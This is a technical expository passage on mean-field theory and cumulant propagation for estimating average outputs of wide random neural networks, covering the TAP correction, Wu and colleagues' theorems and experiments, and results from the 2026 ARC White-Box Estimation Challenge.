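Correlations with random signs did little harm in the earlier sums because they cancelled, but the mean-field approximation can fail when couplings have random signs. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a standard model of disordered magnets, the coupling between each pair of units is β/√n times a random Gaussian number. Each coupling is weak, but a unit has about n of them, and their squares add up to about β² for any n. Basak and Mukherjee point out that the model fails their condition and that the mean-field formula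 gives the wrong free energy.

What the naive equation leaves out is a unit's influence on itself by way of its neighbours. Write Kᵢⱼ for the coupling 2Jᵢⱼ. If unit i leans towards +1, it shifts the mean of unit j by about Kᵢⱼ(1 − mⱼ²)mᵢ, and unit j passes a share Kᵢⱼ of that shift back. The naive equation counts the returned push as if it were independent evidence. In 1977 Thouless, Anderson and Palmer published a corrected equation that subtracts it:

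mᵢ = tanh(Σⱼ Kᵢⱼmⱼ − mᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ²(1 − mⱼ²)).

The correction contains the squared couplings, which is why their sum matters so much. If each coupling is β/n, the correction is of order 1/n and vanishes as the network grows, but if each is about β/√n, it remains at any network size. Without the correction, the equation then predicts that units start to settle into fixed preferences at β = 0.5, whereas the true value is 1.

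The weights in Wu and colleagues' random networks are also of order 1/√n, but signals in them travel only forwards. A neuron's influence doesn't come back to it within a single run, so no such correction is needed.

Basak and Mukherjee also consider the Hopfield model, an early neural network that stores patterns in the couplings between its neurons. With m random patterns and n neurons, the squared couplings of one neuron add up to roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. The condition therefore holds if the number of patterns grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and fails if the two grow in proportion.

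### Mean-field theory of training

Training also makes neurons influence one another, because each adjusts to what the rest already compute. The theory is simplest for a network with one hidden layer, which this literature calls a two-layer network after its two tables of weights. Its output is an average over neurons:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Gradient descent updates neuron i according to the error f(x) − y(x), where y is the target, multiplied by the gradient of neuron i's own contribution and averaged over inputs. The other neurons affect this update only through f, and each supplies 1/n of f. In a wide network, each neuron therefore behaves like a small particle in a field that the whole population creates.

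If the neurons start with independent random weights and n is large, f follows a path that hardly depends on the particular draw. Each neuron then follows the same rule from its own random start, so any fixed number of neurons remain nearly independent draws from one distribution, which changes during training. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos. *Mean-field Neural Networks* (Rotskoff, 2020) presents a law of large numbers, by which the output approaches its infinite-width limit, and a central limit theorem, by which the remaining fluctuations are of order 1/√n. The standard bounds hold for a fixed length of training and weaken as that length increases.

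In Wu and colleagues' networks the final weights are of order 1/√n, so contributions with random signs can produce an output of order 1. With the factor 1/n, random signs would give an output of order 1/√n, which is close to zero in a wide network. A larger output would require contributions that tend to share a sign.

### Independent neurons, correlated activations

Propagation of chaos is a theorem about the random weights of different neurons. The estimator holds the weights fixed and deals with how activations vary together as the input changes, so the theorem does not prove that neurons are independent in the sense the estimator requires.

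Two neurons with independently drawn weights can respond to the same feature. Let u be a direction of length 1 in the input space, and let each neuron's weights be u/3 plus an independent random vector of length about 1. When the input space has many dimensions, the random vectors are nearly orthogonal. For Gaussian inputs, the shared direction accounts for a tenth of the variance of each neuron's weighted sum, so any two of these sums have a correlation of about 0.1. Adding neurons doesn't reduce this correlation, and at width 1,000 the variance of the total of these sums is about 100 times the estimate that assumes independence.

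A short calculation shows that this is unavoidable. Write c(θ, X) for the contribution to the output of a neuron with weights θ on input X. In the infinite-width limit, the output f(X) is the average of c(θ, X) over the distribution of neurons. Now draw two neurons independently from that distribution, take the covariance of their contributions over inputs, and average over all such draws. Since the draws are independent, the averaging can be done inside the covariance, which gives

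average covariance = Cov(f(X), f(X)) = Var(f(X)).

The contributions of a mean-field network are positively correlated on average, unless the output is the same for every input. If the network answers +1 and −1 equally often, the average covariance is 1. Treating the contributions as independent over inputs would wrongly imply that the output's variance is of order 1/n, and so that a wide network gives nearly the same answer for every input.

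As in the earlier sums, this error affects averages only after the output passes through a threshold or another layer. Conditioning on the input would remove the error, because the contributions are independent draws once the input is fixed, but doing this one input at a time is just sampling. An estimator instead needs a short list of features to condition on in place of the whole input.

A recent theorem gives some hope that the list can be short. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks of fixed depth with an output average over neurons, as above. Instead of gradient descent they use Bayesian learning, which starts from random weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data. They measure the difficulty of a target y by

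s(y, ε) = limsup −(1/n) log P(error ≤ ε),

where P is the probability that random weights at width n achieve a mean squared error of at most ε, and the limit is over growing n. They call s the reduced entropy. For inputs made of d values of ±1, they prove that the infinitely wide network can learn a family of targets from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when s is polynomial in d. This is also equivalent to some network of polynomial width computing the targets with an error that goes to zero.

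To prove this, they shrink an infinitely wide solution to a small network with nearly the same output on every input. They keep a sample of neurons along a limited number of "active" directions, where the data has shaped the weights. In the many remaining "lazy" directions, they replace what the neurons learned with fresh random noise and show that the output barely changes. This is encouraging for an independence-based estimator, because it would have only a few shared directions to track and many that act as noise. But finding the active directions from the weights of a real network is a separate problem. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that ordinary training finds these solutions, or that their constants are practical.

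For the converse, Vaintrob and Hänni start with a small network that computes the target and build a wide one by replacing each neuron with many slightly noisy copies. Each contribution is small, but the copies of one neuron are almost perfectly correlated, so the width is a poor guide to the number of separate computations. The theorem also covers parity, the hard case from the earlier sums, because small networks can compute it. An average over many small contributions can therefore be as hard to analyse as any small network. In a later post, Vaintrob announces further papers, written with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, arguing that several other reasonable ways of drawing random weights also favour functions that small circuits compute.

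### The Vaintrob–Greenspan programme

Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan work at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation that applies statistical physics to neural networks. In 2026 they began *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts to persuade interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, to use mean-field theory. They aim to describe what networks learn and do not propose a method for estimating average outputs.

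Mean-field approximations make two assumptions. The first is that the background, meaning the combined effect of all the neurons, determines how each neuron behaves, at least statistically. The second is that the neurons together make up the background. Each bakery in a large economy responds to prices in the same way, while closing one bakery hardly affects the economy. Combining the two assumptions gives an equation that the background must satisfy, like m = tanh(βm) but with a distribution of neurons in place of the single number m.

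Vaintrob and Greenspan regard the first assumption as the more doubtful. Stated precisely in a footnote, the assumption is that small parts of the system are, to leading order, conditionally independent given the background. They expect this to hold when each part interacts with many others, as in a fully connected layer, and to fail in systems with strong local effects, such as an Ising model on a two-dimensional grid.

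Their demonstration uses a network with two inputs and one wide hidden layer. The trained neurons' weights, plotted as points, form a four-leaved clover. They then froze this network and trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. These neurons formed the same clover, and a network assembled from them had a very similar loss to the original. When they instead froze a network closer to a Gaussian process, the new neurons failed to match it.

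The result supports the claim that neurons are independent draws given the background, though only on one small task. It also illustrates how this differs from independence over inputs. All 2,048 neurons read the same two inputs, so their activations can't be close to independent over them.

They cite a more demanding success in work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. The mean-field equations predicted the distribution of the trained neurons, including the wave-like features that earlier researchers had found by inspection. They also predicted how much data the network needs before it stops memorising examples and starts to generalise, which is a phase transition like the Ising model's at β = 1.

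Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that the hidden layers of infinitely wide networks do learn in the mean-field limit. They are answering a common objection that such networks are too simple to matter, because the early layers stay frozen at their random starting values in the best-known limit, the neural tangent kernel. They attribute the freezing to how that limit scales the weights. This has partly persuaded at least one critic, who credits conversations with Vaintrob and Hänni in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* and finds parts of the infinite-width work much more interesting than expected.

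One reader of the series asked whether the method needs a large excess of neurons, and what happens in a small network that has to run many circuits on the same neurons. Vaintrob replied that filling out the whole cloud of neurons might take exponentially many, but that an accurate output takes far fewer. On almost any given input, the output is an average of n numbers, so its error is about log(n)/√n. He thinks the hard part is proving that a well-behaved distribution exists. For circuits that share neurons, he uses a modified theory that adds a term for their interference, and he concedes that small widths fall outside the usual mean-field setting.

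Another critic argued that the theory turns a distribution of data into a distribution of neurons without explaining either. The critic read Vaintrob as claiming an indirect benefit, that a good theory of the data could then be carried over to the network. This is a real limitation for an estimator, because it needs shared features that the mean-field equations don't supply without the data.

Vaintrob has also answered the objection that independent neurons could not cooperate on a complicated task. He models each neuron as having a job, with weights that depend on its job and on the jobs of the neurons it is connected to. Neurons are independent given their jobs, and the list of jobs can be long enough to describe any circuit. He expects this model to fail when a circuit relies on one neuron or a handful, which he thinks happens in real networks. An independence-based estimator would have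 trouble with the same circuits, because a few large terms would dominate the sum.

Strictly, only infinitely wide networks can be in the mean-field regime, so Vaintrob and Greenspan reject the question of whether real models are in it. They ask instead which mechanisms in a finite network resemble the mean-field limit, and they expect the best results for shallow mechanisms. Where local effects matter, they look to renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for discarding fine detail in stages. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalisation to find guarantees, or at least diagnostic tests, for when small fluctuations in a network can safely be ignored.

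Existing theory also leaves out much of what an estimator would need. According to PIRAMID, the division of Principles of Intelligence that runs this work, most theories of how networks learn features summarise a network by its input–output behaviour. PIRAMID's researchers are still developing a mean-field model that includes the covariances between hidden neurons.

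## Cumulant propagation in wide networks with random weights

Untrained networks with random weights are the simplest place to test whether width helps an independence-based estimator. Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on these networks, and their results are the most direct evidence that width helps.

Wu and colleagues trace the method to Frey and Hinton, who in 1999 published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output when its input is Gaussian. Gast and Roth carried means and variances through networks in 2018, without covariances. Fischer and colleagues (2022) and Wright and colleagues (2024) added the covariances between neurons. Fischer and colleagues also used separate cumulants for each class of input when they trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, which resembles conditioning on the answer in the earlier example of 100 heuristics.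 Christiano and colleagues described cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in 2022. Wu and colleagues add an explicit algorithm for networks at any order K, an analysis of its error, and two corrections without which it fails.

### One layer, step by step

The algorithm starts from the input distribution, whose only non-zero cumulants are the variances, all equal to 1. It then updates its estimates twice in each layer, once for the weights and once for the activation function.

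The first update follows from the fact that cumulants are linear in each variable. If zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, then

κ(zᵢ) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ κ(xⱼ),

κ(zᵢ, zₖ) = Σⱼₗ WᵢⱼWₖₗ κ(xⱼ, xₗ),

and the same pattern holds at higher orders. This step adds no error of its own, but it is expensive. Updating the cumulants of order K takes about n^(K+1) operations.

The activation function is harder because the cumulants of its outputs depend on the whole distribution of its inputs. Wu and colleagues write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin He₀(x) = 1, He₁(x) = x and He₂(x) = x² − 1. For a standard Gaussian x, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, which makes them convenient when z is nearly Gaussian. If z has mean μ and variance σ², the expansion is

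φ(z) = Σₖ (1/k!) cₖ σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ).

Each coefficient cₖ is the average of the k-th derivative of φ over a Gaussian with that mean and variance. So c₀ is the average output and c₁ is the average slope. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, so its c₁ is the probability that the neuron is active.

For two neurons whose inputs are jointly Gaussian, the expansion gives a formula that Wright and colleagues derived:

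Cov(φ(zᵢ), φ(zⱼ)) = Σₖ (1/k!) cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)ᵏ, starting at k = 1.

Wu and colleagues extend this formula to cumulants of any order by adding up all the ways in which the inputs' cumulants can link the neurons. For three different neurons, one of the largest terms is c₁c₁c₁κ(z₁, z₂, z₃). Others have the form

c₁(1) c₂(2) c₁(3) Cov(z₁, z₂) Cov(z₂, z₃),

in which neuron 2 links the other two. These terms remain even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. The activation function therefore creates three-way dependence out of pairwise covariances, and an estimator with K = 2 discards it at every layer.

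The full sum has infinitely many terms for a ReLU. The algorithm keeps only the terms that are large enough to matter at the chosen K, according to its error analysis. With K = 2, it keeps only the k = 1 term for the covariance of two different neurons.

### A neuron's mean when K = 1

With K = 1, the algorithm treats each weighted sum z as Gaussian and uses the exact average of a rectified Gaussian,

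E[max(z, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σg(μ/σ),

where g is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ, as before, is the probability that it falls below a given value.

In the first hidden layer, μ is 0 and σ² is about 2, so each neuron's average output is about 0.56. The output's mean square is 1, so its variance is about 0.68.

A second-layer neuron's μ is the weighted sum of those averages and is typically about 0.8 or −0.8. The algorithm estimates the neuron's variance as 0.68 × 2, or 1.36, so σ is 1.17. If μ is 0.8, then μ/σ is 0.69, Φ is 0.75 and g is 0.32. The average output is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 1.17 × 0.32, or about 0.97. If μ is −0.8, the average output is about 0.17.

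The neuron with the higher mean also has the higher variance, 0.86 against 0.17. The algorithm keeps only the layer's average variance, about 0.51, and passes that to the third layer.

The first-layer averages are exact, so the method makes no error on a network with one hidden layer. Errors begin in the second layer, where the weighted sums are not exactly Gaussian and the variance estimate leaves out the covariances between first-layer neurons. At width 256, those covariances typically raise or lower the variance of 1.36 by about 0.09, and at a hundred times that width the change would be about 0.009.

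### Why the dropped terms shrink

Wu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the typical size of the weighted sums' cumulants, for polynomial activation functions and fixed depth. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Cumulant of the weighted sums | Typical size | At width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or variance of one neuron | constant | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/√n | 1/16 |
| Third cumulant | 1/n | 1/256 |
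| Fourth cumulant in which every neuron appears an even number of times | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Any other fourth cumulant | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/4,096 |

Skewness fell only as 1/√n in the earlier sums of equally weighted independent terms. It falls faster here because the weights have random signs. A sum's third cumulant contains the cubes of the weights, about half of which are negative, so most of it cancels. The fourth cumulant contains fourth powers, which are all positive, so they can't cancel.

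Dropping a quantity of typical size 1/n adds about 1/n² to the squared error. An estimator with K = 1 can therefore drop covariances between neurons and still have a squared error of order 1/n, and one with K = 2 can drop third cumulants and have a squared error of order 1/n². In general, the squared error is of order 1/n^K. Doubling the width should halve the squared error at K = 1 and divide it by eight at K = 3.

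The Hermite expansion also converges faster in wider networks. Two first-layer neurons at width 256 have a typical correlation of 1/16. With the variances scaled to 1, the k = 1 term of their output covariance is 0.0156 and the k = 2 term is 0.0003, about 2% as large. Kuang and Lin (2026) calculate these covariances exactly instead of truncating the series. According to Wu and colleagues' analysis, using the exact values would hardly change the error in wide random networks.

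### The terms that width does not shrink

A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at every width. The covariance formula then gives the neuron's own variance, and its terms no longer fall quickly. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, they are

0.250 + 0.080 + 0.007 + … = 0.341.

Keeping only the first term makes the variance 27% too low, however wide the network is. The next layer's averages depend on these variances, so they are also wrong.

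Wu and colleagues' first correction is to treat repeated neurons separately, using what they call power cumulants. A neuron's variance is E[φ(z)²] − E[φ(z)]², and both parts are averages over a single Gaussian variable, which have exact formulas for ReLU. Third cumulants in which a neuron appears twice can be rewritten in a similar way:

κ(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ) = κ(xᵢ², xⱼ) − 2E[xᵢ] κ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The right-hand side contains only cumulants of different neurons, or of their squares, so truncating the expansion is safe again.

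The second correction applies when K is odd. As the table shows, some fourth cumulants are as large as the third cumulants, so an estimator with K = 3 that dropped all the fourth cumulants would have a squared error of order 1/n² instead of 1/n³. Storing every fourth cumulant at width 256 would take about 183 million numbers. Wu and colleagues store only one, the sum of κ(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ, xⱼ) over all i and j, which they call the full trace. This is enough because the next layer's weights are random and have no preferred direction, so only the total affects the estimate at the required accuracy. When K = 1, the stored number is the sum of the neurons' variances.

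They then removed both corrections and measured the error on networks with four hidden layers. The error stopped falling with width, as their analysis had predicted, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. The K = 1 case shows why. Without the stored variance, the method treats every weighted sum as having variance 1, so it estimates first-layer averages of 0.40 when the true value is about 0.56, and extra width doesn't reduce this error.

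Width therefore reduces only the effects of dependence between different neurons. An estimator that also relies on width to remove a neuron's dependence on itself will be wrong however wide the network is.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, and Gaussian inputs. Both concern the squared error, averaged over random weights, as the width grows.

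The first theorem is that cumulant propagation can reach a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes the same time, because it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The second theorem is that when ε² is at most of order 1/n², cumulant propagation can take time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n. In both theorems, the target error may shrink as fast as any fixed power of 1/n but no faster, because otherwise K would have to grow without limit.

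The faster method stores the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form, which Wu and colleagues call factorised. With K = 3, there are about n³ third cumulants, and multiplying them by the weights takes about n⁴ operations. The factorised method stores them as sums of products of entries from three smaller tables and multiplies each table by the weights instead, which takes about n³ operations and gives exactly the same estimate. But the tables grow by 6n columns at each layer, so the total number of operations grows with the square of the depth.

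The speedup can be larger than the second theorem guarantees. For a target of exactly 1/n³, sampling takes about n⁵ operations and the factorised method takes about n³. If the target is slightly stricter, K has to rise to 4 and the factorised method takes about n⁴ operations, while sampling still takes about n⁵. The theorem guarantees only a factor of n so that it covers this case too.

These results leave out constants that depend on depth and on K. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is proportional to (L/n)^K, which would make deep networks much harder to estimate.

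The proof doesn't cover ReLU. A polynomial has finitely many non-zero Hermite coefficients, so its expansion ends. ReLU's expansion is infinite, and Wu and colleagues don't expect it to converge at any fixed width. They expect only that a fixed number of terms becomes more accurate as the width grows. That would be enough for the theorem, but it hasn't been proved. ReLU's coefficients also grow without limit as a neuron's variance approaches zero, so a proof would have to show that very small variances are rare enough.

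Hanin (2024), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, had already found a similar structure in the annealed case, where the weights vary. To leading order in 1/n, a layer's cumulants of order k depend only on the previous layer's cumulants of order k or lower. Wu and colleagues needed separate bounds for fixed weights.

### Tests against sampling

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4. For each setting, Wu and colleagues averaged the squared error over all output neurons and five random draws of the weights. They estimated the true averages by sampling 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) inputs, far more than the compute budget of any tested method allowed.

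At width 256, the factorised methods outperformed sampling with the same amount of arithmetic by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. A form of sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The measurements of how error changes with width are the most relevant to the argument. In networks with four hidden layers, the error of cumulant propagation closely followed 1/n^K once the width n was large. Sampling's error doesn't depend on width, so cumulant propagation becomes more accurate relative to sampling as networks get wider. ReLU networks showed the same pattern that the theory predicts for polynomial activations, which suggests that the missing part of the proof is a technical gap. Networks with GELU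 and tanh activations gave similar results at width 256.

At small widths the method performed poorly, especially in deep networks, and raising K could make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues omitted from their plots any result whose error was more than ten times that of a single random run. The expansion may not converge at fixed width, which could explain why adding terms sometimes makes the estimate worse. Each extra order helps only if the width is large enough to make the new terms small.

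The comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations, and the advantage is smaller in running time. Wu and colleagues left out of their counts repeated work that more efficient code would avoid, but they didn't write that code. Their programs also spent most of their time on a small share of the operations, which ran slowly in Python. On current graphics processors, cumulant propagation still beat sampling for two hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it was often slower overall. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap.

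### Estimating rare outputs

The rare-event test used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, with a threshold at 3 replacing the ReLU in the last one. The probability of exceeding 3 varies widely between neurons. A typical neuron in the fourth layer has a mean about 1.1 away from zero and a standard deviation of about 0.9. By the Gaussian estimate, a neuron with mean 1.1 exceeds the threshold on about 1.6% of inputs, and one with mean −1.1 does so on about two in a million.

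Wu and colleagues compared the factorised method at K = 3 with sampling that used a similar amount of arithmetic, which allowed N = 5,695 runs. They divided the results into seven ranges of true probability, each covering a factor of 10, and used 205 random seeds in all. They measured the typical error as a share of the typical probability, so always guessing zero has an error of 100%.

Sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N, here about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had an error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller, where sampling's expected error is about 1,000%. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

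One alternative used sampling to measure the mean and variance of each input to the threshold, then assumed the input was Gaussian. This did better than guessing zero but worse than cumulant propagation. Using cumulant propagation instead of sampling to find the mean and variance made little difference. Most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, which fits the earlier calculation in which a skewness of 0.1 raised the probability of exceeding 3 by 44%.

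The other alternative also measured the third cumulant by sampling, and it came second to cumulant propagation. So the third cumulant improves the estimate, and calculating it from the weights is more accurate than sampling it with the same amount of arithmetic. For rare outputs, the method succeeds partly because it tracks a dependence that a simpler independence-based estimator would drop.

### Independence by construction

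These networks have no task, and nobody selected their neurons for responding to useful patterns, so the neurons are not heuristics. Their independence comes from the way Wu and colleagues drew the weights, so the experiments can't show whether training produces weakly related components. The experiments do show that if the weights are independent, width makes the remaining dependences between neurons small enough to calculate or ignore.

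The sizes in the table rely on this independence. In the second layer, the covariances between first-layer outputs typically changed a neuron's variance by only 0.09 because each neuron's weights were independent of those covariances. If one neuron's weights had the same total size but pointed in the direction in which the first layer's outputs vary most, its variance would be about 4.4. The K = 1 estimate would still be 1.36, and extra width wouldn't reduce the difference.

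An estimator with K = 2 would correct most of that error because it includes the covariances. But training could align weights with third or higher cumulants in the same way. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network has random weights before training.

Near-copies of a neuron would cause another problem. If two ReLU neurons have inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.95, their outputs have a covariance of 0.318. The K = 2 algorithm keeps only the first term of the series and estimates 0.238, which is 25% too low. Power cumulants don't correct this, because they give special treatment only to a neuron paired with itself. Adding more near-copies, as Vaintrob and Hänni do in their construction, makes a network wider without shrinking this error.

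## Depth and width in the 2026 estimation contest

At width 256, cumulant propagation easily beat sampling in networks with two or four hidden layers but began to lose to it at eight. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on cumulant propagation. ARC acknowledged in its announcement that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it was very confident that they could be improved. The contest has since used networks of very different depths and widths, so its results show how the two together affect the method.

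### Task, score and budget

Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a ReLU network and estimates each last-layer neuron's average output over Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd draws the weights the same way Wu and colleagues do and compares the estimates with averages over a very large number of runs of the network. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write their programs.

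Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, gives the score as

score = (mean squared error) × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation used, B is the budget, and lower is better. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros. For plain sampling, halving the number of runs doubles the squared error and halves C/B, so the score stays the same until C falls below a tenth of the budget.

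The table gives the shapes and budgets from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last row is based on the assumption that one run takes about 2n²L operations.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Depth L | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| L/n | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
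| Budget in operations | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Runs the budget allows | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |

The results so far are provisional. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and a participant on AIcrowd's forum says the winners will be announced on 15 November. Most of the detail comes from participants' write-ups, which report the participants' own measurements and were often written with help from language models. Many of the strongest entrants have published nothing.

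### What the ratio of depth to width predicts

In full, the depth conjecture of Wu and colleagues is that the squared error is at most

c_K (L/n)^K,

where c_K is a constant that depends only on the order K, and the error is divided by the variance of a single output. They base this on a heuristic analysis, not a proof. In their own tests at width 256, the error grew roughly as L^K once L was large. They believe that a method without sampling could avoid this growth, as sampling does, but finding one is an open problem.

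For K = 3, (L/n)^K is 1/512 in Phase 1 and 1/262,144 in Phase 2. The constant is the same in both phases, so if the error follows the bound, it should be 512 times smaller in Phase 2. Quadrupling the width accounts for a factor of 64, and halving the depth for a factor of 8. For K = 2, the error should be 64 times smaller in Phase 2.

The conjecture also suggests why a higher order might not help a deep network. Going from K = 2 to K = 3 multiplies the bound by (c₃/c₂) × (L/n). If c₃ were eight times c₂, the extra order would leave the bound unchanged in Phase 1 but reduce it by a factor of eight in Phase 2.

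### Phase 1: sampling ahead at depth 32

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Several of them use the fact that these networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. An entry can therefore account for the input's length exactly and average only over its direction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaces random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions. The entry scored about four times better than plain sampling on the public leaderboard.

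Methods that avoided sampling did worse. Pepper built one that tracked means, covariances and a reduced set of third cumulants, with corrections learned from half a million other networks. It scored about three times worse than plain sampling. Pepper calculated that tracking all the third cumulants exactly would use between 1.4 and 3.4 times the whole budget.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a participant compiled with help from a language model, lists the published methods. One of them, Team Puffi's compressed fourth-order method, was more accurate than the standard third- and fourth-order methods, but its squared error was still about eight times that of a well-chosen set of directions.

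Team Puffi had more success using cumulants to support sampling. Its best entry ran the network on fixed directions and compared the averages at layer 9 with an analytic estimate. It then used the difference to correct the final answer, which reduced the squared error by about 18%. According to jamesrahenry, this entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling. Two entries with far better scores disappeared from the leaderboard after a final rescoring, and no published method explained their accuracy.

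The first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* includes the clearest measurement of the effect of depth alone, made by the participant hyojun_kwon. At width 256, the gain from ARC's third-order program fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the program was also unstable. Its error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over successive doublings of the depth, whereas the conjecture implies a factor of 8 each time. The error may therefore grow faster than the conjecture allows when L/n is as large as 1/8.

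### Phase 2: cumulants ahead at width 1,024

AIcrowd made the network wider and shallower for Phase 2 to make cumulant methods more competitive, but still expected 16 layers to be difficult.

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. Its squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, and it used a quarter of the budget. 504aldo directed the work, and a language model wrote all the code. 504aldo estimates that analytic methods are about 200 times ahead of sampling for networks of this shape.

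That figure compares scores with plain sampling. If the best sampling methods kept their sevenfold Phase 1 advantage over plain sampling, the lead over them would be closer to 30. The leaders in September had slightly lower errors than 504aldo and used only about 15% of the budget. 504aldo doesn't know how they did this, so the leaders' results can't yet count as evidence for cumulant propagation.

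The next table compares squared errors in the two phases. The sampling figures assume the full budget, while the covariance method used about 1% of it in Phase 1 and 2% in Phase 2.

| Squared error | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Means and covariances (K = 2) | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Third cumulants as well (K = 3) | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

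The third-order figure for Phase 1 is inferred from Team Puffi's report that its own error, 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, was 77% lower. The figure for Phase 2 is from an early version of 504aldo's entry, which did not yet estimate the fourth cumulants.

From Phase 1 to Phase 2, the error fell by a factor of about 270 for K = 3 and 15 for K = 2. To compare these with the conjecture, we divide each error by the variance of a single output. Multiplying the sampling errors by the number of runs, 65,000, gives variances of about 0.04 in Phase 1 and 0.08 in Phase 2. After this adjustment, the errors fell by factors of about 500 and 30, compared with the predicted 512 and 64. The close agreement for K = 3 is partly luck, because the figures come from different programs tested on different networks. But both methods improved by far more than sampling could, since sampling's error on this scale doesn't depend on the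 network's shape.

Even the covariance method scored about three times better than plain sampling in Phase 2, whereas it would have scored about nine times worse in Phase 1.

The compute budget also changed between phases, which complicates the comparison. It grew eightfold, but so did the compute needed for each run, so sampling could still use the same number of runs. The larger budget didn't make the third-order method easier to fit either. By 504aldo's count, the algorithm as Wu and colleagues published it would take 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget, and the same formula gives 1.9 times the Phase 1 budget. 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget through better algebra, compression and faster matrix multiplication. Better programs therefore explain some of the improvement in scores, though they affect compute use more than accuracy. Width and depth also changed together, so the contest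 results alone can't separate their effects.

### Why errors in the mean persist

In a deep ReLU network, the activations for different inputs become more similar in later layers. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, studied this in very wide networks by holding two inputs fixed and averaging over random weights. They wanted networks that behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a test case for a conjecture about when rare properties of a network have short explanations.

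The correlation between outputs for different inputs provably decays to zero with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero for a standard Gaussian input. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU doesn't, because its average is about 0.4, but subtracting that average from its output fixes this. The width must also grow fast enough, which for most activation functions means exponentially with depth.

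If two inputs have correlation k in one layer of a wide ReLU network, their correlation in the next layer is

C(k) = [√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)]/π.

Two unrelated inputs start with k = 0. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.93 after 16 and 0.97 after 32.

This is an annealed average, but it also describes a typical network with fixed weights. A fraction 1 − k of a layer's mean-square activation changes with the input, which is 68% after one layer, 7% after 16 and 2.5% after 32. The rest comes from the neurons' average activations, which the contest asks entrants to estimate. Plain sampling therefore becomes more accurate in absolute terms as the network gets deeper, and an analytic method has to estimate the averages very precisely to compete.

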